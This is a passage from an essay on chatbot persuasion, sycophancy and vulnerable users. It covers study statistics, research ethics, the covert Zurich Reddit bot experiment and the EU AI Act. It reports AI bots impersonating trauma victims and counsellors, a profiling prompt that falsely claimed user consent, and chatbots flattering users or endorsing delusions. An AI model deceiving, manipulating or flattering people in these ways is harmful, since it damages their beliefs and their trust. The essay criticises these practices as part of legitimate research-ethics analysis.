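Measurement error matters even more when the aim is to identify individuals. The AI knowledge scale in the food study had a reliability of about 0.7. At that level, fewer than half of the people who score in the top 10% would do so again on an equivalent test. If a company used such a scale to flag users, it would flag many of them because of how they happened to answer that day.

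Finally, most trials are too small to detect the differences researchers are looking for. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose N people take part in a trial, and half of them talk to a persuasive chatbot. In each group, half the people have high trust in AI and half have low trust, and beliefs have a standard deviation of σ.

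The main effect is the difference between two averages, each based on N/2 people. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is:

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the chatbot's effect on trusting people minus its effect on the others. It involves four averages, each based on only N/4 people, so its standard error is:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice that of the main effect. Suppose the chatbot moves trusting people by 25 points and the others by 15. The main effect is 20 points and the interaction is 10, so the interaction is half as large with twice the standard error. Its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so raising that ratio to match the main effect's takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

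How many more people the trial needs depends on how much the chatbot's effect differs between the groups. If it moves one group by 30 points and the other by 10, the interaction is as large as the main effect and takes only four times the sample to detect. The first section gave a figure of four for the same reason. Its interaction was 10 points per standard deviation of the trait, half the 20-point main effect, so the chatbot would move people one standard deviation above average by 30 points and those one standard deviation below by 10. If the chatbot affects only one of the groups, the trial needs no extra people.

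A trial needs about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and about 5,600 to have the same chance of detecting an interaction of 0.15. The trials of flattery had about 800 participants per experiment in one project and 1,364 in another. The trial with 76,977 people was easily large enough, but it didn't measure the traits discussed here.

A small trial can also mislead when it does find an interaction. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. The estimate of that interaction reaches statistical significance only if chance inflates it, and Gelman calculates that significant estimates will be more than three times too large on average. A screening programme based on such a result would perform far worse than its designers expected.

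### Changing the situation instead

The reasoning experiments allow a comparison of traits and circumstances on the same scale, namely how often people adopted the adviser's answer.

| Comparison | Difference in how often people adopted the answer |
|---|---|
| Need for cognition one standard deviation above average, rather than one below | 8 points lower |
| 90% confident in a correct answer, rather than 50% | 22 points lower |
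| A one-line hint, rather than a conversation | 25 points lower |
| Feedback showing that the adviser had always been wrong, rather than no feedback | 27 points lower |

These comparisons aren't perfectly fair because they come from different sets of conversations and the feedback was about as strong as possible. They still suggest that the circumstances of a conversation can matter several times as much as the trait most clearly linked to resistance in these experiments.

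Another advantage of feedback is that it helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice, not just doubt the chatbot more. In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, payment and feedback made people reject far more of the chatbot's wrong advice but follow slightly more of its correct advice (92.2% against 87.6%). A trait that makes people stubborn would make them follow less of both kinds of advice.

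The risk also depends on the chatbot's settings. Science News reports that telling models to supply many facts, instead of simply to be persuasive, raised their effect on opinions from about 8.3 to almost 11 points. It also cut GPT-4o's accuracy from roughly 80% to 60%. Developers could protect people, whatever their scores on a trait questionnaire, by avoiding such instructions or checking the facts before users see them.

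Slightly reducing everyone's risk can prevent more harm than fully protecting a few people. In the screening example, suppose the company fully protects every user it flags. With a correlation of 0.2, this prevents 220 of 1,000 cases. If the company instead flags nobody but changes the chatbot to lower everyone's liability by a tenth of a standard deviation, the share of users above the threshold drops from 1% to about 0.76%, which prevents about 240 cases. With a correlation of 0.4, matching perfect screening would take a reduction in liability about twice as large, which is still small.

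The best argument for targeting is that general measures can have drawbacks for everyone. A blanket warning about chatbots may make people doubt accurate answers, and constant reminders to check sources would irritate millions of people who don't need them. A company might as well give everyone a measure that is cheap and harmless, but it makes sense to reserve an expensive or intrusive one for people at high risk. That requires a predictor good enough to find them, and an intrusive measure does the most damage to people the company flags by mistake.

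Feedback is also harder to provide outside a laboratory. Nobody tells a user the next day that the chatbot's advice about a rash or a marriage was wrong. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often subtle and comes from sources that may themselves be unreliable. Developers could provide some feedback by showing how often a model has been wrong on similar questions, at least where answers can be checked.

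A person's messages to a chatbot may be a better guide to helping them than a trait score. A user who writes that they haven't slept for three days and think the chatbot is sending them coded warnings has given more specific information than a personality questionnaire could. The chatbot can respond to that message without classifying the user first.

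## How to study vulnerable people ethically

The most direct way to find out whether schizotypy or psychosis risk changes a chatbot's effect would be to randomly assign people with these traits to a misleading or flattering chatbot. But such a chatbot may hurt these people most. If researchers exclude them, the risk to them stays unknown, and companies will keep offering them chatbots that nobody has tested with people like them.

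Vulnerable people are also hard to exclude from studies. Buck and Maheux recruited young adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. At the rate they found, a persuasion trial with 1,000 similar people would include about 280 at elevated psychosis risk, whether or not the researchers asked about it. Most of them will never become psychotic, but researchers who don't screen for risk can't learn from the few who might, or look after them.

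### Consent, risk and selection

People high in schizotypy or psychosis risk can usually decide for themselves whether to join a study. They need to know that the chatbot may mislead or flatter them, that this could affect what they believe, and that they can leave at any time. Researchers can check that they understand by asking them to explain the study in their own words. Someone who was able to consent at the start may become delusional during the study, so participants should name a friend or relative in advance and agree on when the researchers may call that person.

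Deceiving study participants poses a special risk to suspicious people. If someone who fears that others are plotting against him learns that researchers secretly programmed a chatbot to mislead him, he has new evidence for that fear.

The usual test of low risk works badly for chatbot studies. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst defines a low-risk study as one with only the sort of risk people face in daily life. Millions of people now talk to sycophantic chatbots every day. Taken literally, the definition would let researchers expose a delusional person to a chatbot that endorses delusions, because that person may already be using one at home. An ethics committee should instead compare the study's risks with those an ordinary, healthy person faces in a day, and count anything beyond them as a risk the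 study creates.

Selection of participants is fair when the people who take the risk belong to the group that could benefit from the findings, and when researchers couldn't have got the same findings from people at lower risk. Recruitment can put pressure on people. Patients approached by their own clinic may think their care depends on saying yes, and a large payment may tempt somebody short of money to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse.

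### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to take part. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who reconsider award the commenter a "delta".

The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes AI-written replies to 1,061 posts. Some replies drew only on the post itself, and others came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For the rest, a separate model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics so the reply could be tailored to them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for this profiling. In them,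 the researchers falsely told the model that the users "have provided informed consent" and said it needn't worry about ethics or privacy.

Some accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that a Zurich researcher submitted the plan to the university's ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four studies, the only one to use AI bots. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers later broke the forum's ban on undisclosed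 AI content. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers later introduced personalised ones without new approval.

It is unclear who was responsible for the study by then. According to the summary, the committee approved it. The university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment began, so responsibility lay with the researchers. Yet its ethics commission told the moderators that it had given the principal investigator a formal warning. Apparently nobody outside the team supervised the work while it ran, which would be far more dangerous in a study of people at risk of psychosis.

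The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April 2025. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that one moderator, Logan MacGregor, felt violated. He had joined because the forum was "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans there. Losing that trust harms the whole forum, including people who never encountered one of the bots.

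The researchers replied that people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them, so only an unaware audience could show what a malicious user of AI might achieve. They also said that people on this forum ask for counterarguments, that a team member had read every comment before it was posted, and that their 10 to 15 posts a day were negligible compared with the forum's 7,000.

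Hurst would waive consent only if a study is low-risk, no other method can answer the question, the knowledge is worth it, and participants learn the truth as soon as possible and can withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, as a researcher asks a head teacher before studying a school. She thinks the study probably could not be called low-risk because of the invented trauma therapist, though she concedes that a committee might not have foreseen this.

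The researchers also had alternatives. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its users. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first, but would have declined this study. Neither option would have shown how people react when they are unaware of the experiment, so the researchers had a point about realism. But a refusal by a forum's moderators isn't the kind of practical obstacle that justifies proceeding without their permission.

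The knowledge gained was worth less than the headline result suggests. Personalised replies won deltas 18.0% of the time and generic ones 16.8%, compared with 2.7% for human comments. However:

- The team discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted, leaving 478. If people tended to delete a post after a reply they disliked, the remaining posts would flatter the AI.
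- Nobody assigned posts at random to human or AI commenters. The AI skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, so people and the AI may have answered different kinds of post.
- A delta is a public acknowledgement of a good point. It doesn't show what the poster believed a week later.

The profiling intruded most on people's privacy, but it made a difference of only 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. "Bad science is bad ethics," as Dominique Sprumont, head of a Swiss cantonal ethics commission, told Swissinfo.

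The researchers eventually apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the university opened an investigation and promised that its committee would consult online communities before future experiments. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) later examined the covert bots' tactics. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the Zurich experiment unethical but, as their title indicates, don't want such research to stop.

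### Telling people that a study involves deception

Studies that obtained consent have since weakened the claim that participants must know nothing. Velez and colleagues told voters at the outset that they might encounter persuasive information, then had a chatbot argue covertly with some of them for eight weeks. Their software immediately alerted the team to sensitive or unsafe conversations. Jones and colleagues disclosed more, telling participants in the consent form that some deception was necessary and promising a full explanation afterwards. Participants who received no feedback still often followed an adviser that had been wrong every time.

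A warning may still make people more careful, so these trials could underestimate what an undisclosed campaign would achieve. Velez and colleagues list their participants' awareness as a limitation. Researchers can report this limitation in an article, and it is a less serious problem than experimenting on people who never agreed.

Researchers can also ask for consent to deception long before a study. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* recruited only people who had said, when they joined Prolific, that they would accept studies involving deception. About 87% of Prolific's members had said this. Many had answered months earlier, so they were unlikely to be thinking about the question during the experiment. The researchers revealed the deception at the end.

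This works well for most topics but poorly for schizotypy. The 13% who refuse may be unusually suspicious, and leaving them out could make suspicion look less important than it is.

Some kinds of deception are much less dangerous than others. An ethics committee approved *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which gave chatbots incentives that participants didn't know about. The researchers limited conversations to everyday requests, excluded self-harm and other extreme topics, and explained the hidden incentive to everyone at the end of the session.

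### Whether a debriefing restores earlier beliefs

In a debriefing, researchers explain what they did and why after the study ends. This is easiest when they know the truth about the claims they used. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), researchers ended the experiment by telling people whether their persuader had been human and giving them the correct answers, except to questions about future events. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, researchers showed people false medical claims, including myths about urine therapy, and corrected each one immediately afterwards.

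If a chatbot has talked someone out of supporting a basic income, researchers can reveal in a debriefing that it was arguing one side on purpose, but they can't tell the person what to think, because questions of opinion have no correct answer. The ethics statement by Velez and colleagues doesn't mention a debriefing.

Correcting a false belief can work on average and still fail many individuals. In the conspiracy experiments, a corrective conversation left people less convinced than they were at the start, by 5.8 points in the first study. Costello and colleagues report a t-value of 6.5 for that change, so its standard error was about 0.9 points. If between half and two-thirds of the 1,092 participants heard the case for a conspiracy theory, individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 21 to 24 points. If those changes were normally distributed, about two in five people would finish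 more convinced than they began. Part of this is people giving a slightly different answer each time, but researchers should report how many participants end up worse off, as well as the average change.

The correction may also have been too narrow. Hearing the case for one conspiracy theory increased belief in others that never came up in the conversation, and it also increased trust in AI. Rebutting the false claims about that theory wouldn't necessarily undo either effect.

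The effects of flattery are even harder to undo. A debriefing can reveal that the chatbot was told to agree, but by then the user may have sent an angry message to a sister or quit their job. Researchers can ask people in a single-session study not to act on the conversation until after the debriefing, but they can't do this in a trial that lasts weeks. This is a strong reason not to assign anyone to weeks of extra flattery about their own life.

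### What safer designs can establish

Other designs avoid giving a vulnerable person a more harmful chatbot than they would otherwise use. Each suits a different question, so none can replace all the others.

| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Donated chat logs | What users and chatbots wrote, and in what order | People tend to donate logs after something has gone wrong |
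| Health records | How often clinicians notice apparent harm | Clinicians miss cases or don't write them down |
| Diaries | Whether symptoms rise before or after heavier use | A third factor can change both |
| Simulated users | How a chatbot replies to someone in crisis | A program has no beliefs to damage |
| Trials that reduce sycophancy | Whether the flattery people already receive affects them | Removing flattery may not mirror adding it |
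| Harmless test claims | Whether a trait makes people easier to persuade | Results may not apply to beliefs about oneself |

Research on chat logs and public posts poses more risk to privacy than to physical safety. A log may name a spouse or a colleague who never consented. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper that researchers withdrew after complaints from the Reddit community it was about. The researchers had ethical approval, but that didn't prevent the distress.

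In a diary study, people at risk might answer the same few questions every evening for a month about their sleep, time with the chatbot, contact with friends and how sure they are of a particular belief. If bad nights usually come before long conversations, illness may be driving chatbot use. If conviction rises the day after a chatbot has agreed with someone, however well they slept, a feedback loop between user and chatbot looks more plausible. Daily questions could draw attention to a troubling belief, so they should be brief and also ask about good experiences.

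Simulated users let researchers test conversations that would be unethical to try with a patient. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) combines a simulated target of persuasion with a study of consenting people, and uses a language model to judge how human the simulated conversations appear. Besides using realistic wording, a valid simulation must change its beliefs when people do, and by similar amounts. In a study of traits, these changes must also vary between simulated users as they do between people.

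Researchers can also ask people to read manipulative conversations instead of taking part in them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants discussed such scenarios with a moderator after being warned that some might be misleading or upsetting. They could skip any scenario, but nobody did. This method shows what people notice and dislike in someone else's conversation, which may differ from what would influence them in their own.

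Researchers can best study misleading arguments by using harmless claims. The reasoning questions that Jones and colleagues used have little bearing on anyone's life. For example, a person who wrongly believes for ten minutes that melting ice will make a bath overflow is not harmed. Researchers can use such questions to test whether suspicious people resist an adviser both when it is right and when it is wrong, without bringing up anyone's delusions.

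A trial that reduces sycophancy would come closest to showing whether chatbots harm vulnerable people. Researchers would recruit people who already use a chatbot every day, randomly assign half of them to a less sycophantic version, and leave the rest with their usual one. After four weeks, everyone could have the less sycophantic version. Nobody would receive more flattery than they would have had anyway, and random assignment would rule out loneliness and lack of sleep as explanations for a difference between the groups.

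Recruiting enough people is difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial needs about 785 participants. In the survey by Buck and Maheux, 53 of 952 young adults were both at elevated risk and using AI several times a day. At that rate, researchers would have to screen about 14,000 people, even if everyone eligible agreed to take part. Adjusting for participants' initial symptoms would reduce the number needed, but the trial would still require several research centres or a chatbot company's help.

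### A staged protocol

These designs can be put in order, so that people at high risk take part only after the safer stages have answered what they can:

1. **Simulated users.** Researchers run the planned chatbots through long scripted conversations that include delusions and suicidal thoughts. They drop any version that endorses delusions or fails to discourage self-harm.
2. **Harmless claims.** Adults from the general population complete trait questionnaires, including one on schizotypy, some weeks before a chatbot argues for true or false answers to reasoning questions. They learn the correct answers in the same session.
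3. **Supervised conversations.** People with high schizotypy scores but no current illness discuss a minor everyday problem with a candid or an ordinary chatbot while a researcher is present.
4. **Reduced sycophancy at home.** People at elevated risk who already use a chatbot daily take part in the four-week trial described above.

Before the last two stages, a questionnaire would select people for a clinical interview. The interview is needed because most people the questionnaire flags aren't ill. Clinicians would offer care instead of a place in the trial to anyone who is currently psychotic, manic or suicidal. The trial therefore couldn't show how a candid chatbot affects people during an episode, so that evidence would have to come from records and donated logs.

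Participants can't be completely anonymous in such a trial. Buck and Maheux never learned who their participants were and gave everyone information about crisis support. This approach suits a single survey, but it would leave researchers unable to reach someone who stops sleeping in the second week. A clinic could hold the names and telephone numbers while the research team works only with codes.

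If a participant mentions suicide or harming someone, reports secret messages from the chatbot, or sleeps less than four hours two nights in a row, an on-call clinician should contact them the same day. The clinician then decides whether the person should leave the trial. Cutting off the chatbot automatically could make things worse for someone who talks to nobody else.

The trial as a whole also needs a stopping rule, enforced by people who didn't design it. Suppose that 5% of participants would get noticeably worse in four weeks whatever chatbot they used, and that the first 50 people receive the candid version. The monitors could pause the trial as soon as six of them get worse. The chance of reaching six is about 4% if the candid version makes no difference, and 95% if it raises the true rate to 20%. A single suicide attempt or hospital admission should trigger an immediate review.

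A study in which nobody comes to serious harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, which is about 3/n. The rate could therefore be as high as 6% if there are no cases among 50 people, and nearly 0.4% if there are none among 800. To have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 7,700, the frequency in the American records, researchers would have to follow about 23,000 people. Only health records or a company's own monitoring could cover that many.

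Follow-up should continue for at least several months, whatever the early results. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned second survey because the first had found such a small effect. That makes sense in a study of average opinion, but in this trial the average effect could be small even if two people became seriously ill.

### Protection or targeting

A score that identifies people who need protection would also help anyone who wants to exploit them. A chatbot company could use it to give some users more candid answers, but a seller of fake cures could use it to choose whom to target.

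Weak predictors are more useful for exploitation than for protection. In the screening example from the previous section, the weaker questionnaire flagged 10,000 people, of whom 220 came to harm. The 9,780 false alarms are a serious problem for a service that wants to protect people, but to a fraudster they are only 9,780 wasted messages. Approaching 10,000 people at random would find about 100 victims, so using the questionnaire more than doubles that number.

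Tailoring the arguments barely helped in the Zurich experiment. This is limited reassurance, because a manipulator may gain more from choosing whom to talk to, and the experiment didn't test that.

A system can infer people's traits from what they write, without a questionnaire. The Zurich system used 100 public posts and comments, while a chatbot company may hold years of private conversations about health, money and family. Some chatbots already summarise what they know about their users. Velez and colleagues asked participants to bring such a summary from their usual chatbot so that the new one could continue from it. Wrong inferences can also do harm. A model might label someone as prone to psychosis because they write about ghosts, when they are actually planning a novel. That person will probably never learn of the label or get a chance to correct it.

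Publishing data adds to the risk. Costello and colleagues put the conversations from their conspiracy experiments publicly online, which helps others check the work. Logs of delusional conversations need tighter control, because removing a person's name does little to hide their identity if they have posted the same theory, such as one about faster-than-light travel, under that name elsewhere. Researchers can let others analyse such logs on a secure server, and can publish the average relation between a trait and harm without releasing a program that scores individuals.

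Secret targeting would also be hard to catch. Velez and colleagues argue that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot's replies change. But if a company manipulated only users with high vulnerability scores, auditors with ordinary accounts would see nothing unusual. To detect the manipulation, they would need test accounts whose histories resemble those of vulnerable people.

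### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour, on purpose or in effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

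Most of the traits that might affect susceptibility aren't on the Act's list. Schizophrenia would often count as a disability, since it can be a long-term mental impairment. A high score on a psychosis questionnaire might not, because it isn't a diagnosis. Low need for cognition and high bullshit receptivity are neither disabilities nor social situations. Loneliness might count as a social situation, but a court could easily decide otherwise, because the Act's examples are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

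Another ban in the same article partly fills this gap because it protects everyone, vulnerable or not. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and significant harm is again a condition. A company that used scores on any trait to find gullible customers and then lied to them could break this rule. The rule is much harder to apply to a chatbot that flatters everyone because its training rewarded agreeable answers, since there may have been no intent to manipulate.

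Both bans concern behaviour, so neither is likely to apply if a chatbot convinces somebody of a conspiracy theory but the person does nothing harmful as a result.

Article 5 also doesn't forbid companies to calculate a vulnerability score. Its ban on social scoring covers inferred personality characteristics, but only where a score built up over time leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. The ban might apply to an insurer that raised someone's premium because of how they had talked to a chatbot, but probably not to a chatbot company that used the score to choose which advertisements to show.

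The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to data about health, ethnic origin and political opinions, which would cover a psychosis score and two of the five attributes in the Zurich profiles. Scores for cognitive reflection or intellectual humility are covered only by its general rules for personal data.

The AI Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Participants in a university trial therefore rely mainly on data protection law and the ethics committee for protection, and in Zurich the researchers were free to ignore the committee's advice.
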